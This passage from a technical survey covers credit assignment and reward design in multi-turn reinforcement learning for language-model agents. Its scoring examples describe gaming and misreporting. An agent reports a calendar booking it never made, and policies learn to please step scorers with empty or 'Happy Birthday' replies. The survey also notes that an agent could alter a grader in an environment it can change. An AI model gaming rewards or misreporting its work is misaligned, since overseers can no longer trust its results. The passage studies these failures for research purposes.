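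The critic also needed careful tuning. Its learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, and slight changes to either rate could make training fail. The best settings were $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$, so much of a turn's credit still came from what happened later.

### SWEET-RL: a critic that sees the solution

An agent working with a person often has to ask questions before it can act, and it is hard to tell from the transcript alone whether a question was worth asking. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic information that the policy never sees. In the main task, the agent has up to ten rounds to write a Python function from a vague description. It can question a simulated colleague, which is a language model that can read the reference code. Ten hidden tests determine whether the agent succeeds. During training, the critic can read the reference code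 too.

This critic skips $V$ and learns the advantage directly:

$$A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)},$$

where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $c$ is the reference solution, $a_t^l$ is the $l$-th of the response's $L$ tokens, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. To train it, Zhou and colleagues take two rollouts of one task with different rewards and minimize

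$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_tA_\theta(o_t^+,a_t^+,c)-\beta\sum_tA_\theta(o_t^-,a_t^-,c)\Big).$$

The plus sign marks the better rollout, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Only the totals have to agree with the outcomes, so the critic can attribute the difference to any of the turns. For each turn, the policy then generates 16 responses, the critic ranks them, and training makes a response from the top half more likely relative to one from the bottom half.

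The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 15,000 stored conversations.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful rollouts | 28.2% |
| Preferring better rollouts as a whole, without a critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a separate numerical output | 36.2% |
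| SWEET-RL, without dividing by response length | 3.6% |

The trained model matched GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time. But when the critic couldn't see the reference solution, training with it worked less well than training without a critic. With only 3,000 training samples, even the full method did worse than the version without a critic, because the critic hadn't learned enough. So the result supports using critics that have plenty of training data and information the policy lacks. In software repair, that information could be the correct patch, but a live service seldom provides an equivalent.

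Models that score intermediate steps are also called process reward models. In mathematics, they usually score each step for correctness. AgentPRM, a process reward model for agents that *InfoPO* (2026) cites, instead scores steps by their promise and progress.

### IGPO and TRACE: scoring a turn by what it reveals

When the task is to find a short answer that the trainer already knows, a language model can act as a critic without further training. The trainer measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer before and after each turn. A search that returns the decisive document raises that probability, and an irrelevant search leaves it about the same.

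According to *A²TGPO* (2026), information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO) credits each turn with the change in the probability that the policy itself assigns to the true answer, which takes one extra pass through the model per turn. *CIGPO* (2026) adapts the idea from writing search queries to choosing which passages to read from a fixed set of documents.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a frozen copy of the starting model, so that the measure stays the same while the policy changes. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The value after $k$ calls and the credit for the next call are

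$$V_k=\log(d_0/d_k),\qquad V_{k+1}-V_k=\log(d_k/d_{k+1}).$$

Credit therefore depends on the share of the gap that a turn closes. A turn that cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 gets a credit of $\log 2\approx0.69$, while one that cuts it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets 0.02. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of tool calls, so an agent can't raise its total by adding steps that don't shrink the final gap. If the gap goes from 4 to 2, back to 4 and again to 2, the credits are $+0.69$, $-0.69$ and $+0.69$, which add up to the same total as going straight from 4 to 2.

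A search may return only links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. For example, if the credits for the search, opening the page and the next turn are 0, 0.69 and 0, the search's averaged credit is $0.8\times0.69/2.44\approx0.23$. After averaging, the totals no longer cancel exactly. TRACE then adds a fraction of the averaged credit to the usual GRPO advantage.

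Tao and colleagues trained search agents with up to 60 tool calls per rollout. The table gives average scores on four tests of difficult search.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.4 | 29.5 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 16.7 | 32.5 | 29.7 | 38.1 |

GiGPO, which credits turns by matching identical states, did worse than plain GRPO here. This strengthens the suspicion that its gains on ALFWorld and WebShop depend on how often states recur there. On one of the four tests, the smaller model scored 30.0 with GRPO, 32.4 when credit was the plain change in log-probability, and 35.5 when it was the ratio. Looking too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9, and weighting turn credit too heavily lowered it to 31.1. These comparisons are based on single training runs.

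TRACE needs a short correct answer, but a bug can have many correct patches, and a good patch may look nothing like the reference. The probability of the reference patch could therefore be a poor measure of progress. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using signals from running the code instead. Their tasks are also searches, which don't change what the agent is searching. TRACE is therefore good evidence that finer credit helps in long episodes, but it provides little evidence about environments with state.

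### HCAPO: judging turns in hindsight

A trainer can also ask whether an action looks more likely once the outcome is known. The hindsight ratio compares the probability of an action given eventual success with its ordinary probability:

$$\rho_t=\frac{h(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(\text{success}\mid s_t)}.$$

The second equality is Bayes' rule, and it shows that the exact ratio contains the same information as a perfect critic. For example, an action that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 has a ratio of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

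Earlier hindsight methods trained a separate model to estimate $h$. HCAPO, by Tan and colleagues, instead puts the successful outcome into the policy's own prompt and measures the probability the policy then assigns to the action it took. It divides the action's hindsight score by the average score of all actions in the rollout, rather than by the action's ordinary probability, and limits the result to a set range. This departs from the formula because actions from different states have different ordinary probabilities, so a routine action can score well just because its wording is easy to predict.

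HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the discounted final reward, normalizes the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage. It drops any negative hindsight credit in a successful rollout. If the reward for failure is 0, the product is 0 at every turn of a failed rollout. HCAPO therefore can't pick out the good first turn in the three-turn example, but TRACE can credit such turns.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HCAPO raised success from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Spreading credit over neighbouring turns brought the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%. Without this smoothing, HCAPO did about as well as GiGPO had with the same model. States often recur in both tasks, and the advantage of hindsight should be larger where they don't. HCAPO needs an extra pass through the policy to score the actions, which *GraphHCA* (2026) seeks to replace with a direct formula.

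### Critics over more than a hundred turns

Most of these tasks last no more than a few dozen turns. *Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to play the video game *Super Mario Land*, where an episode often takes more than 100 turns. At each turn the model sees the current screen, reasons in text and chooses which buttons to press, and a bad jump can end the episode.

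One objection to critics is that building one from a second large model nearly doubles the memory and computing that training needs. Shi and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by using a small convolutional network, a kind of image-processing model long used to play video games. It takes the screen as input and gives one estimate per turn.

They compared methods on one difficult stretch of the first level, with up to 380,000 training samples and at least two runs per method. PPO with the small critic improved far more, and more steadily, than the methods without a critic. Of those, only GRPO with a single reward for the whole episode made visible progress. Giving GRPO a reward at every turn did not help. Training only on actions with positive advantages made PPO even more stable, but GRPO still performed poorly.

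The full system began with a short stage of supervised training and was then trained by reinforcement learning on five levels. Its average progress rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage reached 1,355.

This is the best evidence here that a critic can work over a long episode with lasting consequences, but the game is easy for a critic in two ways. It rewards forward movement at every turn, so the critic doesn't have to credit 100 decisions from one final result. One screen also shows most of what matters, whereas the state of a repair is spread over many files and a transcript of perhaps 100,000 tokens, which a small image network can't process. Shi and colleagues also did not compare the critic with branching from saved states, which game emulators usually make easy.

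### Luck, and models that judge themselves

A change in estimated value partly reflects luck in the environment. For example, a model might call an unreliable service that returns useful data half the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5 before the call, 0.8 if the call works and 0.2 if it fails. The same action therefore gets $+0.3$ when the call works and $-0.3$ when it fails. With an accurate critic these average to zero, so luck adds noise to the training signal but doesn't bias it.

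The averaging fails if the estimates are wrong in a consistent direction. In TRACE, for example, the frozen model's input includes the agent's own queries. A query that names the right answer could raise that answer's probability even if the search finds nothing to support it. Zhang therefore treats critics, process reward models, judges and probability ratios as predictions, not measurements, of an action's effect unless someone has checked them against real continuations.

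A trainer can do part of that check without restoring any states, even on a live service. For example, the trainer can collect all the turns at which the critic estimated a 70% chance of success and see whether about 70% of those rollouts succeeded. But a critic can pass this test and still credit the wrong action, if the agent tends to take that action when it is already likely to succeed for reasons missing from the critic's input. To detect this error, the trainer has to restore a state and try a different action.

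IGPO and HCAPO carry a further risk because the policy's own probabilities determine its credit. A model tends to assign high probability to its habitual phrasing. If HCAPO gives such phrasing extra credit, the update makes it even more probable, which could feed the repetition that Wang and colleagues called the echo trap. HCAPO restrains this by limiting the ratio and by using the final reward, so that a habit that leads to failure gains nothing. TRACE breaks the loop by using a frozen model to estimate credit. The choice of frozen model seems to matter little, since a copy from step 200 of training gave 36.1 on the same search test, compared with 35.6 for the starting model.

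A frozen judge can still judge responses poorly. In the *SWEET-RL* experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave an untrained Llama-3.1-8B the reference solution and asked it to choose between candidate responses. This helped a little, but its choices often depended on length and format rather than on whether a response was useful. A critic trained on the outcomes of the stored conversations chose better.

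## The view that the reward should say more than success or failure

Comparing rollouts and training a critic are both ways to divide an unchanged reward among the turns. Other researchers want to change the reward so that it also reflects how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, which parts of the task the agent completed, and what it damaged.

### Grading a state instead of an answer

In mathematics, the verifier only has to check the final answer, using a script or, where many phrasings are acceptable, a language model. When an agent changes an environment, its last message is weak evidence of what it did. The verifier may also have to examine the final state, the steps that led to it, side effects on things the user never mentioned, and the time or tool calls used.

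Suppose a user asks an agent to book a 30-minute meeting with Priya on Tuesday afternoon without moving any other appointment. The agent can read calendars, create, edit and delete events, and send a final message. A designer might write three checks:

- The message check looks for a confirmed time on Tuesday afternoon.
- The database check looks for one 30-minute event with both people, at a time when neither has another event.
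- The check for forbidden changes compares every other event with a copy saved before the episode.

| What the agent does | Message | Database | Forbidden changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the meeting and reports the right time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reports a booking it never made | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Deletes Priya's dental appointment and books that slot | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Does nothing and says so | Fail | Fail | Pass |
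| Books 2 p.m. but tells the user 3 p.m. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Deletes a team meeting, then restores it | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Each check misses something that another one catches, and all three miss the errors in the last two rows. The verifier has to compare the message with the database to catch the wrong time. It needs the log of actions to catch the temporary deletion, because the calendar looks right at the end even though the whole team received a cancellation notice.

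With those two repairs, the reward could be

$$R=c_{\text{message}}\,c_{\text{database}}\,c_{\text{safe}}-0.005\,n,$$

where each $c$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $n$ is the number of tool calls. Multiplying the checks means that a good message can't make up for a deleted appointment. A correct booking in 12 calls earns 0.94. The cost term has a drawback, though. If a serious attempt takes 12 calls and has less than a 6% chance of success, the agent does better by giving up at once, so a designer may prefer to charge only successful episodes.

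Real calendar requests can also be ambiguous. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, an environment in which agents have a limited view of other people's calendars. Agents succeeded on about 90% of tasks that gave a calendar's exact identifier, and about 40% of tasks that described the calendar in ordinary language. The designer has to decide which calendar a vague request refers to before writing a database check.

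The same article gives two examples of misleading scores. In a task to draw a pelican on a bicycle, structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes from a model that had not learned to draw the bird. In a painting project, attempts that timed out during rendering scored 0, as if the model had painted badly. The developer fixed this by giving those attempts no score and leaving them out of the group.

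### The case for partial credit

Under the reward above, an agent that finds a free slot but books an hour instead of 30 minutes scores no better than one that never opens a calendar. If all eight rollouts in a group fail in different ways, they give GRPO almost no useful training signal, although partial credit would still rank them. Shen and colleagues' planning problems had exact partial credit because a solver provided the best result, but most tasks need a rougher measure.

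For software repair, the obvious measure is the share of tests that pass. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) compared it with other rewards on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 90 tasks and tested it on 25.

| Reward | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4% |
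| Pass or fail on the full test suite | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B, a small judge model | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

The pass-or-fail reward failed because training used groups of four attempts, and if a model solves 4% of tasks, about 85% of such groups contain only failures.

The 22% is harder to interpret. Wang and Ammanabrolu say in their setup that they report the share of tests passed for SWE-Gym, which is also what the best reward is based on. The 22% figure is consistent with that, since a success rate from one pass over 25 tasks would be a multiple of 4%. So the experiment shows that training raised the share of tests passed, but it doesn't show how many more bugs the agent fixed.

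They also varied how often rewards arrived in TextWorld, a text adventure game where an agent might have to find a keycard, unlock a chest and take what is inside. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 29% of games. RLOO, in the table below, compares each rollout with the mean of the others.

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
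| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

More frequent rewards helped in three of the four comparisons, but with PPO, training at the middle setting produced no gain. With 100 test games, each figure has a standard error of about five points, and the results don't include the variation between training runs.

Some comparisons favour sparse rewards. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent reached 68% with sparse rewards and 54% with simple turn rewards. But the sparse run also used three times the learning rate, and the paper attributes 70% of the gap to that and another 25% to wasted updates. Under dense rewards, about a quarter of the gradient went to turns that only read information and did little to separate good rollouts from bad ones.

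Partial credit can help without being detailed or singling out particular turns. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) started from a model that scored about 0.52 on a multi-turn task. Pass-or-fail training lowered its score to about 0.48, while partial credit spread evenly over each episode raised it to 0.563. Using only three levels of credit (0, 0.5 and 1) raised it to 0.560. Concentrating the credit on individual turns gave 0.510, and shuffling that credit among the turns gave 0.513. The benefit therefore came from ranking rollouts that pass-or-fail scoring treats as equal, and concentrating credit on individual turns removed it. These are averages over five training runs, or four for the shuffled version.

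### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can also change what the agent tries to do. Suppose a repair agent gets a reward of 1 for fixing a bug, and the designer adds 0.1 for each test run because good programmers test their work. An agent that fixes the bug after one test run gets 1.1, while an agent that runs the tests 80 times and fixes nothing gets 8.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal without penalizing it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

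Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising each state is, and adds to each step's reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these terms telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

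Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

In the calendar task, the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has found a free slot, and 0.7 once the right event is in the database. With $\gamma=1$ and no penalty for tool calls, a successful agent receives $+0.3$, $+0.4$ and, at the end, $1-0.7=0.3$, for a total of 1. An agent that finds a slot and then gives up receives $+0.3$ and $-0.3$, for a total of 0.

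The same idea fixes the bonus for testing. The potential is 0.1 whenever the agent has tested its latest edit, and 0 otherwise. The first test run after an edit earns 0.1, and further runs earn nothing. Editing the code again subtracts 0.1, so no repeated cycle of actions yields a net bonus. Ending the episode with tested code also subtracts 0.1.

The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The potential must not depend on the action the agent is about to take. It can depend on the whole history of states as well as the current one, as *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows.
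- The shaping terms must use the same discount $\gamma$ as the return.
- The potential must be 0 at the end of every episode, including those that stop at a turn limit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that leftover potential can otherwise change which policy is best.
- If the designer revises the potential during training, each step must subtract the version in force when it began and add the version in force when it ended, according to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

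Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus the agent can collect only once carries this risk. Suppose one policy solves 50% of tasks without running the tests, and another always runs them but solves only 45%. A one-time bonus of 0.1 for testing gives the second policy the higher expected reward, 0.55 against 0.50.

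The guarantee also limits how much shaping can help, most clearly in GRPO. With $\gamma=1$, shaping changes every rollout's total from $R$ to $R-\Phi(s_0)$. All rollouts in a group share the same $s_0$, so subtracting the group mean removes the shaping entirely. If the trainer instead credits each turn with only the rewards that follow it, turn $t$ gets $R-\Phi(s_t)$. This is the ordinary result minus a baseline, so shaping changes the noise in the update but not its average.

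Potential-based shaping therefore gives no direction on average on a task that the model never solves, if each turn's credit includes all the rewards up to the end. It can speed up learning when the critic is not yet accurate and the algorithm relies more on nearby rewards, as generalized advantage estimation does with $\lambda$ below 1. (If the potential is the critic's own estimate, the shaped reward equals the temporal-difference error from the previous section.) *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the guarantee for software that controls a language-model agent, but sets every potential to 0 in its experiments and rewards only the final result.

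When the reward is the share of tests passed, a failed repair keeps its partial credit, so GRPO can learn from a group in which every rollout fails. But partial credit can also change which policy is best, because a patch that passes nine of the ten tests by breaking the tenth still earns 0.9. As a compromise, *RSPO* (2026) uses dense rewards to guide exploration and the outcome reward to set the final objective.

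### Milestones, judged turns and rubrics

Most designs for agents reward milestones, or have a program or a judge score each turn, instead of using the potential form. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, by Wei, Zeng and colleagues, tests whether the timing of such rewards matters.

In their simplest experiment, the model searches Wikipedia in one turn and answers a trivia question in the next. Programs award up to 0.2 for a working search call, 0.5 for retrieving the answer, 0.2 for correct formatting and 1 for an exact final answer. When GRPO used only the final result, the trained model made no successful search calls and answered no questions correctly. Training on the sum of each rollout's rewards raised the share of correct answers to 33.5%, and crediting the search turn separately raised it to 50.1%.

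That method samples several actions at every turn and continues from each one. With eight samples per turn, a four-turn task would need $8^3=512$ rollouts, so Wei and colleagues used PPO with a critic for longer searches. A program checked the final answer, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each turn. Average accuracy on seven question sets was 44.7%, compared with 43.2% for the outcome reward alone. The share of correctly formatted responses rose more, from 89.5% to 99.9%.

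They also tried Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the RAGEN experiments. Their reward was 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for each box on a target and 0.5 for correct formatting, minus 0.1 for every step before the solution. Giving these rewards turn by turn produced the highest success rate of the methods they compared. But each puzzle had only one box, so reaching the milestone of putting a box on a target also solved the puzzle. Before that, the agent received only the formatting reward and the penalty for each step, so the result is weak evidence that rewarding milestones helps.

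Rubrics suit tasks that no single program can grade. A rubric is a list of criteria, often in ordinary language, that a model judge scores one by one. A rubric for the calendar task might give 0.5 for the right event, 0.3 for leaving other events alone and 0.2 for a clear message. The agent that reports a booking it never made would earn 0.5, and the one that deletes the dental appointment would earn 0.7. To avoid rewarding such serious failures, a designer can make some criteria compulsory, so that failing any of them sets the whole score to 0.

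The judge may also misapply the criteria. In *VICT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that splitting a judgement into criteria is unreliable when no program or recorded evidence can settle whether they are met. They start instead with the checks that a program already makes.

### Tracing credit back from the verifier

The verifier for an agent's task often runs several checks and combines the results into one number. VICT (verifier-instrumented credit tracing) recovers the separate results during training. A programmer writes an adapter that exposes each check, and VICT uses the adapter only if it reproduces the verifier's score within a set tolerance.

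VICT then uses the log to link checks to actions. In the calendar task, one action may have revealed that a slot was free and another may have written the guest list. Next, VICT looks for a small set of checks that explains the result. For a rollout that did better than its group, these are checks whose failure would have lowered the score, and for one that did worse, they are failed checks that would have raised it by passing. VICT finds them by changing the recorded check results and recomputing the score, without rerunning the environment.

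Only actions linked to those checks receive a correction:

$$A_t=A^{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\operatorname{clip}(A_t^{\text{VICT}},-c,c),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correction and $c$ its maximum size. If an agent finds a good slot but invites the wrong Priya, the correction falls on the call that wrote the invitation. When VICT can't link a check to any action, it adds nothing.

The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

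| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| VICT with random links between actions and checks | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| A reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Simply rewarding each check accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over GRPO, and tracing adds about five points on each task. The GRPO figures are identical to those Feng and colleagues published with GiGPO, so the comparison among the other three rows is probably fairer. Unlike the SWE-Gym experiment, this one measures success on whole tasks, so partial credit can't raise the test score directly.

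Li and colleagues also tested VICT on τ-bench, which simulates customer service and checks database edits, forbidden updates, confirmations and the final reply. With VICT, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 56.6% of retail tasks and 45.1% of airline tasks, compared with 51.3% and 40.0% for the best other method.

The adapters took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training on the two main tasks took 12–17% longer. The method is less useful if the agent never gets far enough to satisfy any checks, or if the verifier depends on hidden state. A link shows that an action affected something the verifier examined, but not that the action caused the success. VICT also does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

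### When the policy learns to please the step scorer

A policy trained on step rewards may learn to earn them without completing the task. Wei and colleagues saw this when they treated each search turn as a separate training example. The model earned high turn rewards but averaged 29.3% accuracy, compared with 44.7% when they trained on whole episodes.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the usual practice of adding up step rewards. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the step rewards and step $w$ has the lowest, the return from step $t$ is

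$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Take a four-step solution in which the third step is wrong.

| Step | Reward | Sum of rewards from this step on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With summed rewards, even the wrong step has a positive return, and the model can raise its total by adding steps that score well. Under PURE, extra steps can't raise a solution's value above that of its worst step.

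Cheng and colleagues trained a step scorer on human labels and used it to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. The scorer gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem, so the model learned to write those remarks without solving the problem. Their method, PURE, remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers in about 30% as many steps.

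For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the average score on five tests rose from 39.5 to 48.3 with checked answers alone and to 49.3 with step scores alone. Combining step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3. Most of the last gain came from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5, or nine more correct answers out of 40.

PURE delayed the cheating but did not end it. With step scores alone, the model eventually learned to reply with "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer rated such replies highly because it scored each step without information about whether more would follow. Adding rewards from checked answers prevented this, but when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the run collapsed again at training step 365. Just before the collapse, the model began writing long, repetitive answers that the verifier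 marked as correct.

The choice of scorer also matters. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) repeated the PURE recipe with two scorers of its own. One was trained on human labels, and training the same 7-billion-parameter model with it collapsed in under 50 steps. The other learned from a language model's own judgements, and two of the three models trained with it finished without any sign of cheating.

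All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where one uncorrected error usually makes a solution wrong. An agent in a sandbox can delete a file and then restore it, and PURE would penalize that repaired mistake as heavily as a permanent one. Scoring an episode by its worst step makes more sense for harm the agent can't undo, such as sending a cancellation notice to a whole team. Neither rule helps if the agent can alter the grader, which is possible when the grader sits in an environment the agent can change.

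## The view that the environment should be modelled

Some researchers want to build a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. In the notation used earlier, it estimates $P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$, the probability of each possible next observation given the history and the latest action.

In mathematics, the only transition is to append a token, so the model doesn't need to estimate how the environment will change. In a repair sandbox, the reply to a command depends on files and processes that the agent may never have looked at. An agent that could predict the reply could avoid a harmful command without trying it, and a trainer could use such predictions to produce practice episodes without a sandbox.

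*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's report on a family of world models, cites a proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalize across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. But an agent trained only on rewards might learn one as a by-product, so the proof doesn't show that developers should train a world model deliberately.

Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is used loosely, for everything from learned simulators to models that predict observations and actions together. World models have four main uses for language-model agents: simulating rollouts for training, estimating from stored data how well a new policy would do, teaching the policy to predict consequences, and planning before acting.

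### DreamGym: rollouts without the website

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, a system that replaces the environment with a language model.

1. The policy reads the task and the current page and chooses an action.
2. The system retrieves the most similar transitions from a store of past experience.
3. The simulator, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, reads the task, the history, the action and the retrieved examples. It reasons about what the action would do, then writes the next page and a reward, which is 1 only when the task is complete.
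4. GRPO or PPO updates the policy as usual, and the new transitions go into the store.
5. The simulator writes variations of tasks on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and these join the training set.

The pages are short lists of elements rather than raw HTML, so the simulator has less to predict. To train the simulator, Chen and colleagues took recorded transitions and had a stronger model explain why each action led to the next state. The simulator learned to produce both the explanation and the next state.

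The success rates in the table are averages over both algorithms and three policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters. "Real" means the benchmark's own software, where all the final tests took place.

| Training | Real transitions during reinforcement learning | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena (165 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
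| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Training in a simulated environment came close to training in the real one on WebShop, but did worse on ALFWorld with every policy and algorithm. Simulated training with a short phase of real training added matched or beat full real training on average.

The zero in the table excludes the data used to train the simulator, which came from 3,600 to 5,200 recorded episodes per environment. Chen and colleagues call about ten steps per episode typical, which would make 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions. If these are counted, the version with a final phase in the real environment used roughly 50% to 70% as much real data as ordinary training, rather than the 6% implied by the table. However, existing recordings are often easier to get than new interaction. For WebArena, many came from agents on a public leaderboard.

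The WebArena result is the least certain. Chen and colleagues could run only four servers for the real baseline and reset them only after a full pass through the tasks, so one task's changes could affect the next. The difference between 6.4% and 11.8% is about nine tasks. (Their text puts DreamGym's success on WebArena above 30%, but their own results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%.)

Part of DreamGym's performance also comes from its supply of new tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3% without these tasks, and to 55.8% when the simulator didn't reason before predicting. Training in the real environment, which had no such supply of tasks, reached 65.0%.

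### Simulated screens and tools

A simulator can also produce demonstrations for a model to imitate, without reinforcement learning. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, with no extra training, to simulate web pages and phone screens. The model predicts the next screen as a short phrase, such as "search results for sneakers", drafts the contents in ordinary language, and converts the draft into a structured list of elements. Ordinary code handles predictable actions such as scrolling. A teacher agent explores these screens, and the system then writes an instruction that fits what the agent did.

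Training Llama-3-8B to imitate these episodes raised its success rate on WebArena's 812 tasks from 2.3% to 6.3%. Training on episodes that the same method collected on the benchmark's actual sites raised it only to 4.3%. The actual sites often returned empty search results or required a login, so many of those episodes were of little use for training. A simulated shop can always have the product in stock, which makes for better demonstrations, but an agent also has to learn what to do when a search finds nothing.

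In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented the software as well. A large model wrote 15,096 tasks, each with about four tools of its own and a list of forbidden actions. It then removed details from each request so that the agent would have to ask for them. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, generated the replies of both the tools and the user. The reward was 0 if the agent did anything forbidden. Otherwise it was the average of the share of subgoals completed and the share of necessary questions asked.

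The trained models were then tested on TAU-2, a customer-service benchmark that checks whether the agent left the environment in the right state. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.5% |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0% | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| Also simulated tools, with full instructions | 22.0% | 28.9% | 35.3% |
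| Also simulated tools, with details missing | 34.5% | 38.2% | 57.2% |

The simulated tools helped only when the request left something out. With full instructions, the agent could follow the steps, so rollouts of the same task were similar and gave GRPO little to compare.

A simulator that answers the same call differently each time would add noise to those comparisons. Lyu and colleagues therefore store every call and reply for a task, and reuse the stored reply for equivalent calls. This works for tools that look things up, but it works poorly when the state changes, because each entry records only the call, not what came before it. If an agent reads a calendar, adds an event and reads the calendar again, the stored reply would omit the event. The rollouts in a group also share the store, so an event created in one rollout could appear in another.

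*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows how much a simulator depends on information about the environment's state. Its simulators learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment. Training a tool-using agent in the largest simulator still lowered the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test across 32 applications, from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when each task came with instructions for the simulator, such as which errors to inject, which results to hold back and what final state counts as success. On a second benchmark, MCPMark, the agent's score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 without these instructions and to 33.8 with them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the poor result without instructions to the simulator lacking the information it needed to reply faithfully.

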